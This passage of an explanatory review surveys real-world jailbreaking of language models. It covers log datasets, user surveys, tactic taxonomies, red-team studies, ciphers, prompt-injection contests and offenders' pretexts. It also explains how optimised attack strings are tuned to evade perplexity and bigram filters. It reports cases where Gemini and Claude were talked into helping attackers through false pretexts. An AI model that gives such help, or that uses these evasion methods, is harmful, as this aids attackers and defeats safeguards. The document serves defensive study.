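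Zheng and colleagues also published a table of jailbreaks for LMSYS-Chat-1M, but with a looser definition. They counted an "attempt" whenever Moderation flagged something the user wrote, and a "success" whenever it flagged something the model wrote. A plain request for a sex scene would therefore count as an attempt, even if the user tried no trick. On this measure GPT-4 received 368 attempts in 7,304 conversations, or 5.0%, and produced flagged text in 109. Vicuna-13B received attempts in 3.2% of its conversations, while the larger Vicuna-33B received them in 22.8%. There is no obvious reason why the larger model's users would be seven times as interested in misuse. Zheng and colleagues noticed large groups of near-identical messages that someone may have submitted with a script. A few such users could produce a gap like this, but the published figures don't show whether they did.

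Put side by side, the figures shrink as the definition gets closer to a successful jailbreak:

| What is counted | Share |
|---|---|
| WildChat user turns that at least one classifier flagged | 10.46% |
| WildChat user turns that both classifiers flagged | 3.73% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations with any flagged message | 5.4% |
| WildChat conversations with one of the seven named jailbreaks | At most 0.95% |
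| WildChat conversations in which one of the seven drew a flagged reply | At most 0.49% |

The last two rows divide occurrences by the number of conversations, so they overstate the share of conversations affected if some contain several occurrences. They also leave out every jailbreak that users wrote or edited themselves, so the overall rate of jailbreaking could be higher. Jailbreaks are also a small category in a more recent dataset, *sharetrawl* (September 2026), which labels 1,173 conversations as jailbreaks and 12,564 as misinformation.

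Attempts to get around refusals look much more common when counted by person instead of by message. In mid-2024, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least weekly. About 28% of those who answered the question said they had tried to make it produce something it had deliberately refused, and half of those had tried more than once. Nearly equal numbers said they did it for entertainment, out of curiosity about the chatbot's limits, or to get specific information. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and another thought the chatbot had misunderstood an innocent question.

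The survey's figure is compatible with the low rates in the logs, because the survey counts people and the logs count messages. Someone who sends 500 messages in a year and argues with one refusal counts fully towards the survey's figure, but that argument may be only 0.2% of their messages. The survey's definition is also broad enough to include someone who only rephrased a question, and Grosse and Ebert doubt that "jailbreaking" is the right word for most of the behaviour it covers.

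### How users word their attempts

Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, mined both collections for jailbreak tactics. They began with single-turn conversations in which Moderation had flagged the prompt or the reply. They sent each prompt to a small model with light safety training and kept only those that drew a harmful answer, because they considered prompts this model refused too simple to be interesting. This left about 16,850 prompts. The researchers read around 200 and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then reduced every prompt in the set to its underlying request and listed the prompt's tactics, including new ones. It found 105,438 uses of tactics, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 clusters with similar definitions.

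The most common tactic, at 15.5% of occurrences, was setting the request in an invented scenario. The next most common were giving the model a personality (8.8%), insisting that it comply (8.2%), supplying the first words of its answer (8.0%) and surrounding the request with irrelevant detail (7.0%). Users combined an average of more than six tactics in each prompt. Jiang and colleagues later used the tactics to generate new attacks and training data.

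The 5,688 clusters probably overstate how many distinct tricks users know. The hand-written list in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* includes asking politely, asking for step-by-step output and asking for plenty of dialogue, all of which people do for innocent reasons. When the researchers applied the same method to existing safety-training data, which they considered insufficiently adversarial, they still found about two tactics per prompt. Six per prompt in the chat logs is well above that, so those prompts are more elaborate, but someone who wants a long and vivid story will be counted as using several "tactics" without thinking about safety training.

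The filtering also affected the results. It kept only flagged prompts that worked on one small, weak model, so it included plain harmful requests that the model happened to answer and dropped clever jailbreaks that happened to fail on it. It also excluded all attempts spread over several messages, although about 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one turn. The 7,873 prompts kept from LMSYS-Chat-1M, about 0.8% of its conversations, therefore include both jailbreaks and ordinary harmful requests.

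### Are jailbreaks more complex than ordinary messages?

Creo and colleagues studied how sophisticated real jailbreaks are. They pooled 2.2 million conversations from WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M, ShareGPT, Open Assistant and two public red-teaming events at the DEF CON hacker conference. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if the user's and the model's text both scored above 0.5 for toxicity, and as an unsuccessful one if only the user's text did. This gave 36,288 successful and 73,941 unsuccessful jailbreaks. They treated the other 2.1 million conversations as normal.

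From these they drew a sample of 103,981 conversations and compared the groups on a dozen measures, including length, vocabulary variety, readability, compressibility and how well a language model could predict the text. They measured the differences with Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1 and is the chance that a random conversation from one group scores higher than a random one from the other, minus the chance that it scores lower. Of 36 comparisons, 33 had deltas smaller than 0.15 in either direction, which the researchers considered negligible. The largest delta was 0.20, for length, which means that, ignoring ties, a random successful jailbreak would be longer than a random normal conversation about 60% of the time.

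Creo and colleagues concluded that users are "stuck" at a level of complexity close to ordinary conversation, and that talk of an escalating arms race is mistaken. They also found that the toxicity of users' messages in WildChat stayed about level, while the toxicity of the model's replies fell in June 2023. Zhao and colleagues had seen the same fall and attributed it to an update OpenAI released that month.

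The conclusion about complexity relies on toxicity to identify jailbreaks, which it does poorly. An angry user with an innocent question is counted as an unsuccessful jailbreaker. More seriously, a jailbreak that contains no toxic words is put in the normal group. This would include most encoded requests, many careful role-plays and an optimised string attached to a politely worded question about explosives. These are the attacks that might have turned out to be complex, but the normal group has 2.1 million conversations, so even several thousand of them would hardly affect its averages.

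The study does establish that people who write toxic messages to chatbots write about as simply or elaborately as everyone else. This need not conflict with Jiang and colleagues' count of six tactics per prompt, because an invented scenario is made of ordinary sentences. Measures of vocabulary and compression cannot distinguish a story used to disguise a harmful request from one that somebody wanted to read.

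### A Korean social chatbot

English makes up 78% of the turns in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 53% in WildChat, and both datasets come from sites that offered general-purpose assistants. Users approach a companion chatbot differently. Luda, a Korean chatbot with the persona of a female university student, became famous in early 2021, and its users posted screenshots of their conversations on a fan forum. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) turned 609 of these into a dataset, using labels that three Korean speakers had assigned in an earlier project.

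The labellers judged that the user was testing or manipulating Luda in 309 of the 609 dialogues and just chatting in the other 300. Of the 309, the most common aim was technical testing, with 109 dialogues. In another 70, users raised social controversies to see how Luda would react. In 59, they treated it as a dating simulation or tried to "tame" it, meaning to train it to act as a submissive sexual partner. Another 51 involved harassment or hate speech, and in the last 20 users tried to extract personal information.

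Half is far too high an estimate of how often people tested Luda, because users posted the conversations they thought worth showing to other fans. The labels are more useful as a record of aims that a toxicity score would miss. Taming, for instance, depends on what the user is trying to turn the chatbot into, which may be hard to see in a single message.

The dataset also shows that intent is hard to judge, even with the whole conversation and the user's own title for it. The researchers left out 30 dialogues on which the labellers could not agree. GPT-4 matched the human labels for the user's purpose only 38% of the time, and it tended to label conversations as tests when people had labelled them as casual conversation. Jiang and colleagues relied on GPT-4 for a different task, finding tactics in their English prompts, but a similar bias there would have inflated their counts.

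### Conversations that cause concern without an attacker

Some of the most worrying messages come from people who are not trying to get past anything. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates from the company's own traffic:

| Possible sign of | Weekly users | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
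| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thinking. Some people appear in more than one row. The percentages are small, but 0.15% of every 100 million weekly users is 150,000 people.

OpenAI can draw on all its traffic, which avoids the self-selection of people who visit a research demo, but rare events are hard to measure in any sample. Suppose that 50 of every 100,000 messages express suicidal thoughts, and that a detector catches 45 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. It will raise about 100 false alarms, and the measured rate will be nearly three times the true rate. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially. Even the experts it consulted agreed only 71% to 77%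 of the time on whether a reply was acceptable.

It is harder to say how often ChatGPT handled these conversations badly. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut unsatisfactory replies to suicidal users by 65%, but it does not give the rate before or after. In a test of more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated model met the company's standard 91% of the time. OpenAI chose those conversations for their difficulty, so the 9% failure rate cannot be applied to real traffic. The company also gives no comparable rate for jailbreak attempts, so its figures cannot show whether distress or deliberate attacks account for more of the bad replies.

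These cases matter for red teaming because the input is completely natural. A search program that looks only for ways past a refusal could run for a long time without producing a message like one from someone in the early stages of mania, and refusing is usually the wrong response to that person anyway.

### Has anyone looked for optimised strings?

None of these studies reports a search for optimised strings, so the lack of reported examples is weak evidence that users don't send them. Grosse and Ebert suggest, plausibly, that ordinary users may not rely on heavy optimisation, but they did not ask about it in their survey.

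Jiang and colleagues came closest. None of the 35 tactics they identified by hand was an optimised string, but they had read only about 200 prompts. If 1.5% of the 16,850 prompts (about 250) had contained such strings, a random sample of 200 would still have included none of them about one time in 20. GPT-4 classified the rest, and it might have labelled gibberish as irrelevant distractions. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) has a separate category for automatic attacks, but its data come from a red-teaming challenge whose participants had been asked to break the model.

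A search would be fairly easy to start. When Jiang and colleagues generated optimised strings for comparison, the resulting prompts had perplexities of roughly 2,300 to 4,300, while their own natural-sounding attacks scored about 9. Creo and colleagues had already computed a closely related score for the messages in their sample, but they published only distributions and group comparisons, which would not reveal a few dozen extreme messages. Someone would need to extract the least predictable messages and read them. Many would be program code, encoded data or text in a language the scoring model handles badly. Language is a particular problem in WildChat, which contains 68 of them.

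Even a careful search of these two collections might find few such strings. The best-known method for producing them became public only in July 2023, about a month before data collection for LMSYS-Chat-1M ended. Collection for WildChat continued until the following spring, but anyone able to run an optimiser could instead send the strings to a model through a paid API, without agreeing to let researchers publish them.

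## What do determined attackers send?

The public logs probably contain few skilled attackers. Better evidence comes from people who tried to break a model as part of a class, a job, a contest or a crime. Most of them wrote ordinary sentences, but experts who attacked heavily guarded systems often sent ciphers.

### Students and professionals

For *Guarding the Guardrails*, researchers at Sapienza University of Rome gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The nine tasks included drawing out biased text and getting the model to reveal a secret word. The students produced 1,364 conversations, and the attack succeeded in 185 of them. The researchers labelled the techniques used in each conversation, and many conversations used several.

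| Technique | Conversations | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 15.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 11.9% |
| Planting false or escalating context | 198 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 9.4% |
| No technique | 110 | 6.4% |
| Optimised strings copied from earlier research | 51 | 23.5% |

Impersonation and fiction appeared in 51% of the conversations. Encoding and obfuscation had the lowest success rate of the seven families of technique, but this is weak evidence that natural language works better, because a model this small may be unable to decode an encoded request. A student who gets nonsense back has found a limit of the model's ability, and a more capable model might have understood the request and answered it.

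The copied strings had the highest success rate, working in 12 of 51 attempts. The students had neither the time nor the computing power to run an optimiser, but they could still use its results because the rules let them paste in strings that other researchers had already found. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 37%, so these strings may be no better than role-play.

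Some successful attacks were hard to recognise. When the researchers showed GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful jailbreaks, it identified 66% of them as jailbreak attempts, or 78% when it also had the list of techniques.

Professionals had much more success. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) pitted experienced red teamers from Scale AI against defences that automated attacks seldom broke. Most of the red teamers had tested at least three leading models before release. Up to three of them tried each of 240 harmful requests, and each person had a chat window and 30 minutes per request. The researchers also ran six automated attacks, each limited to a single message, and counted a request as broken if any of the six worked.

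| Defence | People, over several messages | Any of six programs, in one message |
|---|---|---|
| RR, which alters the model's internal activity | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT, a form of adversarial training | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA, which trains the model to refuse even partway through an answer | 87.9% | 68.3% |

People also broke a fourth defence, Cygnet, on 70.4% of the requests, but the team did not run the automated attacks on it because its code was closed.

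The experiment can't show that people are better attackers than programs, because the people could hold a conversation while the programs sent only single messages. About 92% of the human successes took more than one message. The team left out an existing automated attack that works over several messages because nobody had released its code. Li and colleagues also warn against a one-to-one comparison, partly because human red teaming costs orders of magnitude more. Their results do show that a low success rate for single-message programs is a poor guide to what a patient person can extract.

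The red teamers also named the main tactic behind each success. Three tactics worked against all four defences: direct requests, a series of questions that look harmless one at a time, and obfuscation, which includes burying the request among symbols or look-alike characters. So even people typing by hand in a chat window sometimes sent text that an ordinary user would not.

### Ciphers

Unnatural text is much more prominent in the 28 jailbreaks assembled for *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers. The jailbreaks came from the company's bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting weaknesses, from red teamers at British and American government institutes, and from published papers. Most were the work of experienced people attacking deployed safeguards. Of the 28, 19 use ciphers to disguise the request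 and the reply. The other nine rely on methods such as role-play, prompt injection and optimised strings.

Skilled attackers therefore send text that looks nothing like ordinary traffic. The collection can't show how often, because the researchers chose the 28 to cover a broad range of methods and counted each method once, however often people used it.

Part of the contrast with the Sapienza students must come from selection, since their dataset includes every failure and the Anthropic collection contains only methods that somebody thought worth keeping. But selecting for success does not by itself explain why the Anthropic collection has so many ciphers. Among the 185 successful Sapienza conversations, 57% used impersonation or fiction, compared with 51% of the full dataset, and 7% used encoding or obfuscation, compared with 10%.

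Differences in the defences probably explain more. The students attacked a small model that had, at most, some written prohibitions. Scale's red teamers attacked models with stronger safety training but no separate filter for inputs or outputs. Many of the jailbreaks in the Anthropic collection targeted safeguards against biological weapons, and those safeguards include separate classifiers that examine the text itself. A role-play story might persuade the model to answer, but a classifier could still find the dangerous words. A cipher hides those words, though the attack works only if the model can read and write the cipher.

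What attackers send also depends on their skill and the reward. A student in a two-hour class will try whatever comes to mind, such as a story that takes a minute to write. A bounty hunter or government red teamer can spend days on a method that may work for many requests. A developer whose model has no filters could reasonably expect attacks like the students', but adding a filter gives attackers a reason to change what they send.

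### Public contests

Contests draw many more attackers than a company can hire. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. Its targets were AI agents, models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. Competitors could attack an agent directly in chat or plant instructions in material the agent would read.

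Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a later contest that allowed only planted instructions. To succeed, a competitor had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, keep its final reply from revealing the attack. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an email about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

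A few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on these results. Competitors also knew more than most real attackers would, including the conversation so far and the exact action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, rather than an estimate of how often real attacks happen. However, the bound does not account for additional effort. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, so competitors showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

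A third contest compared people with a program. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one, and also invited more than 500 people to try. On a selected subset of scenarios, the people collectively succeeded every time and an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison favours the people, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of hundreds of them broke it.

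An office worker could have written some of the text the search produced. One successful attack looked like a note about a company's record-keeping policy. The results tended to be readable because the search used a language model to propose changes. An investigator who finds a fluent attack therefore can't assume a person wrote it.

### What offenders did

Developers can see some of what real attackers type, and since 2025 they have published many examples. Google's threat analysts reported in November 2025 that attackers were using pretexts much like a con artist's. Google describes one who asked its Gemini model to find weaknesses in an already compromised system. When Gemini declined, the attacker claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking competition, and Gemini helped. The attacker kept using this excuse for weeks.

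Later cases are similar. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a group that told Gemini to act as a security expert and invented a story about auditing routers. It also describes PROMPTSPY, Android malware with a built-in prompt that gives the model a harmless persona. In a suspected state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms.

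Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026. One Russian-speaking operator ran propaganda through a radio station in the Central African Republic and used Claude to score the station's staff. When Claude objected that the criteria were political, the operator gave them neutral labels and kept the scoring. Claude also refused to name real people as militants, so the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. To make these changes, the operator only had to understand what had prompted the refusal.

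Other attackers worked to keep their access. Some stole customers' API keys for AI services, which made the activity appear to come from the keys' owners. One activist hacker ran a month-long campaign this way. Google found groups that registered new accounts automatically and moved from one to the next. These methods let an attacker continue after a ban, but they don't change how a model responds to a request.

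Pretexts work well for hacking because honest people make the same requests. A security consultant and a thief may both want to know whether a router has a flaw, and the model can't check who is asking. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon has fewer believable pretexts and faces stricter filters, which may be another reason the Anthropic collection contains so many ciphers.

These reports are good evidence that simple stories have been enough for some serious offenders, including spies, but weaker evidence that offenders seldom use anything else. A company can only report what it detects, and it has good reason not to publish the details of a method that still works. Anthropic also says it chose its cases because they were notable, not typical. The phishing records had a similar gap, since an attack that fooled the detector completely never reached an analyst.

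### Instructions hidden in pages and files

A prompt injection can reach an AI agent through a web page or file even when the agent's user is honest. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that such an attack may not need any input from the user. Testers should therefore compare planted instructions with the pages, emails and files that agents read, rather than with what users type, and they need to know who can add text to them.

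Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) measured how common hidden instructions are on the public web in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections and checked the matches. They found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. An agent that read 10,000 of these pages at random would have about an 8% chance of encountering an injection.

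To see what the instructions were for, the researchers added examples from two other sources, for a total of 15,387. More than half were meant to make the model produce garbage, such as a long run of random numbers. Website owners wrote many of the others to stop AI companies from reusing their content or to expose automated visitors. Only 13 were meant to steal data. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of the total, so most authors were copying or lightly editing standard texts.

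About 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that a browser does not display. The people who wrote these did not need to avoid raising a reader's suspicion, yet most used plain English. A test that required every attack to fit naturally into the visible text would miss these cases.

Khodayari and colleagues found these injections by searching for particular phrases, which limits what the figures can show. They report that 99% of the injections told the model to abandon its task and do something else, but many of the search phrases were ways of saying that. A fake policy note like the one from Nasr's automated search might contain none of the phrases, and an encoded instruction would contain none, so a phrase search could miss both. Eight per million is therefore better read as a minimum for these pages.

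The hidden instructions seldom worked. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, smaller models followed them up to 8% of the time when given the page as plain text. When the input preserved the page's structure, the rate was 0.2% to 1.1%.

Google searched the same archive and also found mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business and efforts to keep AI agents away. It saw few attempts at theft, and those were crude. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the number of malicious instructions rose by 32%, but Google did not publish the counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands.

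We also can't learn much from a count of random web pages about an attacker who chooses a target. Common Crawl leaves out private email and most social media, and an attacker may need only one document that a particular agent is sure to read. If the attack works, that document could do more damage than thousands of pages asking for random numbers. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions in the system that an AI company used to run automated evaluations. The system revealed its passwords and keys, including keys for several AI providers. The criminal then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days with similar techniques.

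### Is automated search now cheap enough?

The claim that attackers prefer simple methods depends partly on how hard the alternatives are, and AI has clearly made hacking easier. Anthropic found lone individuals running campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. Several used publicly available software that directs AI agents through each stage of a break-in. Most of the techniques were familiar, such as using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched equipment, but the agents worked faster and attacked many victims at once.

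One of these cases closely resembles the search programs that researchers use. A group linked to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware, and keep altering it until none could. This shows that some attackers will automate once agents make it easy, even if earlier phishers were content to blur a logo by hand. But the group was trying to get past antivirus software, not a language model's safeguards.

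There is much less evidence that offenders run such searches against models. Google saw a North Korean group send Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts, but these were about flaws in other software and did not test Gemini's refusals. The criminal who attacked 30 AI companies found one method that worked and adjusted it slightly for each target, which is closer to automating delivery than to searching for new attack text.

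Cost may still deter offenders from using automated attacks. The best-known method for finding optimised strings runs 256,000 trials (500 rounds of 512) to produce about 20 tokens. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues still considered existing automated attacks slow and expensive, and gradient-based attacks unreliable. Scale's human red teamers averaged 13 to 17 minutes per success, depending on the defence. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, that is $11 to $14 of labour, excluding failed attempts. A search program is therefore likely to appeal mainly to someone who wants thousands of answers or faces a filter that no made-up story gets past.

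Google's scan found little sophistication in hidden instructions so far. Google reasonably expects them to become more common and more sophisticated as agents make attacks cheaper.

Sharing jailbreaks could matter sooner than easier ways of discovering new ones. An attacker can apply any of the 28 jailbreaks in the Anthropic collection to a new question by filling in a template and, where necessary, running a cipher. Criminals already sell this kind of convenience. In February 2026 Google described Xanthorox, a service whose sellers claimed it had its own AI model, but which relied on jailbroken commercial ones. A customer of such a service can type a plain request and may never see the jailbreak that the seller adds to it.

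## Does requiring natural text stop automated attacks?

A company could filter messages by scoring how closely each one resembles ordinary writing and rejecting any that are too improbable. Such filters stop almost every optimised string made without them in mind. They stop far fewer when the search program checks its candidates against the same filter, and they do almost nothing to stop jailbreaks that read naturally.

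### What the search programs aim for

An automated attack needs some measure of progress. Counting successes gives a search little guidance at first, because nearly every attempt fails. The best-known method for producing optimised strings, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), therefore scores each candidate by how likely the model is to begin its reply with an affirmative phrase:

score = [log p(t₁) + log p(t₂) + … + log p(t_F)] ÷ F

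Here t₁ to t_F are the tokens of the phrase, and each p is the probability the model assigns to one of those tokens, given the prompt and the tokens before it. GCG uses the gradient to choose which changes to try. Other methods find changes in other ways or have a different objective.

| Method | What it changes | What it tries to increase |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Tokens attached to the request | The chance of an affirmative opening |
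| Random search (PRS) | The same, by trial and error without gradients | The same |
| Evolutionary search (AutoDAN) | A population of jailbreaks written by people | The same |
| Beam search (BEAST) | A continuation that grows one token at a time | The same |
| Rewriting (PAIR) | The wording of the whole request | A judge's score for the reply |
| Fluency-penalised search (FLRT) | Tokens before and after the request | Resemblance to a model without safety training, less a penalty for unnatural text |
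| Trained attackers | The attacking model itself | Judged success, often with a bonus for variety |

GCG and random search don't optimize for readable text, so they usually produce gibberish. PAIR produces sentences because a language model writes its prompts. BEAST is in between in readability because it draws each token from those to which a language model assigns high probability.

An affirmative opening does not guarantee compliance. Thompson and Sklar (*FLRT*, 2024) found that well-trained models such as Meta's Llama 2 could begin by agreeing and then refuse in the same sentence. Thompson and Sklar made a copy of the target model, undid its safety training, and searched for text that made the original behave like the copy.

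Thompson and Sklar wanted readable attack prompts, but readability was hard to specify. They first penalised prompts to which the target model assigned low probability. The search then produced a prompt that was nonsense to a person, even though its perplexity of 17.6 was well within the range of ordinary prose. Other prompts repeated one token dozens of times, because language models assign high probability to a word that has already been repeated. Thompson and Sklar then averaged the perplexity over several models and added a penalty for repetition. With these changes, Llama 2 7B carried out 96% of 520 harmful requests at a perplexity of about 33. A single reusable prompt worked on 88% to 90% of new requests across three small models, at an average perplexity of 118.

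The printed examples of these attacks are mostly grammatical phrases, but they wander from subject to subject in a way a careful reader would notice. A perplexity score is ordinarily a fair guide to whether text is natural, but it is much less reliable after a program has spent thousands of steps lowering it.

Trained attackers require most of the work during training and can then produce attacks quickly. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, rewarded their attacker for each success and added a bonus when an attack differed from others in the same batch. It succeeded on 62.0% of requests to GPT-4o, compared with 35.0% for PAIR, and scored 0.987 for diversity, compared with PAIR's 0.728. Initial training on examples drawn from Jiang's collection of jailbreak tactics, which real users had invented, improved both results; without it, the attacker's success rate was 53.5% and its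 diversity score was 0.863.

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) set out to build an attacker that could pursue goals it had not been trained on. They described each goal in plain language, such as getting a model to write malware, and had a large model write a rubric for scoring attempts. They then used the rubrics to train a small model that had already been through safety training. It became better at attacks with goals held out of its training, even when separate detectors judged the results. Testers can therefore use such an attacker to look for a new kind of failure without first building a classifier for it.

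### The price of resembling a user

Requiring an attack to look like a real message should weaken it, since the requirement rules out candidates that would have worked. Hu and colleagues measured how much. They had a language model write 20,000 prompts for each of 14 kinds of harmful content to attack Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They counted a kind of content as covered if more than 10% of its prompts succeeded. They measured diversity by counting the distinct topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts. Their fidelity ratio is higher when the prompts more closely resemble user messages.

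| Attacker | Kinds covered, of 14 | Average success | Diversity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Untrained, steered towards user text | 8 | 12.6% | 176 | 0.498 |
| Untrained, told to avoid earlier topics | 8 | 16.3% | 225 | 0.474 |
| Trained for success | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained for success and diversity | 12 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Trained for success and fidelity | 12 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
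| Trained for all three | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Attack success trades off against fidelity. Training for success alone produced the least user-like prompts in the table, and adding fidelity as an aim lowered success by 5.3 percentage points. That loss is small compared with the gain from training. The attacker trained for all three aims beat the untrained one on every measure and succeeded more than twice as often.

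Dividing one by the fidelity score shows roughly how far the attacks still were from real messages. Under the scoring model, the most user-like set had about 1.8 times the perplexity of real prompts, and the set trained only for success had about 2.3 times. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the subject matter. Hu and colleagues took their real prompts from ShareGPT, where people post conversations they are willing to make public, so even a plainly worded request for a weapon would look unusual.

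Hu and colleagues suggest prioritizing coverage for discovering risks, diversity for safety training, and fidelity for estimating how often a product will break its rules in live traffic. Fidelity alone is not enough for that estimate, because it measures a prompt's style, not how often people send it.

Even the untrained version suggested that requiring readable text does little to hinder an attack. In a separate test on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, it succeeded on 99.5% against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 12.5% and 3.0% for GCG. Hu and colleagues counted a request as broken if any of 30 prompts worked, and they had chosen those 30 from 1,000 by testing them on open models, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a single attempt would succeed. Both target models date from 2024.

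### How a perplexity filter works

Early filters used a language model to score each message by its perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text. Alon and Kamfonas reported that nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000 (cited in *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026). The score depends on which language model produces it, and it is hard to tell why a particular message scored badly. The scoring model is also a neural network, so an attacker can search for inputs that fool it.

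Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, replaced the language model with a table of counts. They went through about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts and computer code, and counted how often each token followed each other token. A pair of adjacent tokens is called a bigram. The probability of token b after token a is

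P(b | a) = (number of times b follows a) ÷ (number of times a appears)

The researchers add one to every pair's count, so that a pair missing from the data gets a very small probability instead of zero. The filter then slides along the message and scores every run of eight tokens. Eight tokens contain seven bigrams, and the score is

perplexity = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7)

The score for a run of eight tokens is the geometric mean of the seven values of 1/P. The filter rejects a message if any run scores above 38,276. Boreiko and colleagues chose that limit because 99.9% of runs in a held-out sample of natural text scored below it. The filter also passed 99.9% of about 27,600 ordinary instructions from another dataset.

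Suppose that four of the seven bigrams have a probability of 10⁻³ and three have a probability of 10⁻⁶. Multiplying the values of 1/P gives 10¹² × 10¹⁸ = 10³⁰, and the seventh root gives a score of about 19,300, so the text passes. If all seven have a probability of 10⁻⁵, the score is 100,000 and the text fails. The first text passes despite its three rarer pairs because the other four are fairly common. If one of those four also had a probability of 10⁻⁶, the score would rise to about 52,000 and the text would fail.

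The short window matters because a single score for a whole message could miss a short stretch of gibberish within a long stretch of good prose. Among windows of two, four, eight and sixteen tokens, the two longest caught all 95 GCG strings in the sample. Counting sequences longer than pairs made the filter worse, because most sequences of five or six tokens are rare even in good writing, so natural text began to look suspicious too.

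The filter is one part of a complete threat model. The attacker sends one message and receives one reply, and cannot write the start of that reply, remove the developer's standing instructions or change the format of the conversation. The attacker may examine the model's internals and knows exactly how the filter works. Boreiko and colleagues also record how many arithmetic operations each attack needs, so readers can compare attacks by computation as well as success.

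### What happens when the attack adapts

Boreiko and colleagues ran five attacks with 300 harmful requests on ten open models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They then retested the same attack texts with the filter in place. Finally, they changed each attack's search to keep only candidates that passed the filter.

| Attack | No filter | Original attack, filter on | Adapted attack, filter on |
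|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| Evolutionary search | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Beam search | 10% | 9% | 10% |

(The paper gives the filtered GCG average as 0.09, but that is the sum of the ten models' rates. Their mean is about 0.01.)

The filter worked well against the original optimised strings (middle column), but the searches could find more probable text with nearly the same effect (last column). They had used very improbable text because nothing discouraged it. The filter also had no effect on PAIR, as one would expect with prompts written by a language model.

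An optimised string that gets a model to answer a request it normally refuses exposes a weakness in the model. A filter can block the string, but it does not change how the model responds to the inputs that reach it. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the filter, and a company may use the same model in another product that has none. Removing the weakness would require changing the model, for instance by training it on the attacks.

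The filter protected some models much more than others. It lowered random search's success rate from 82% to 63% on Llama 2 7B, but only from 97% to 96% on the newer Llama 3.1 8B. Even without the filter, the attacks on Llama 3.1 used fairly common bigrams. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that Meta may have trained that model to resist gibberish, which would have pushed the search towards more natural text.

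The adapted strings passed the bigram filter but were still far from anything a person would write. For attacks on Llama 2 7B, the typical bigram score fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just below the limit. The same strings' perplexity under Llama 2 was still around 56,000, more than ten times the equivalent limit for that score. The Llama-based filter would have blocked them, though only until the attacker adapted again. In a smaller test with 50 requests, random search succeeded 62% of the time when adapted to either filter, down from 90% with no filter.

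Passing the bigram filter took about 1.5 times as much computation as an unrestricted attack, and passing the Llama-based filter took about seven times as much. Boreiko and colleagues argue that the Llama-based filter gives a false sense of security, because it makes the weakness harder to find without making it any smaller. Athalye made much the same argument about image classifiers. A sevenfold increase in computation would do little to deter someone who plans to share the resulting attack.

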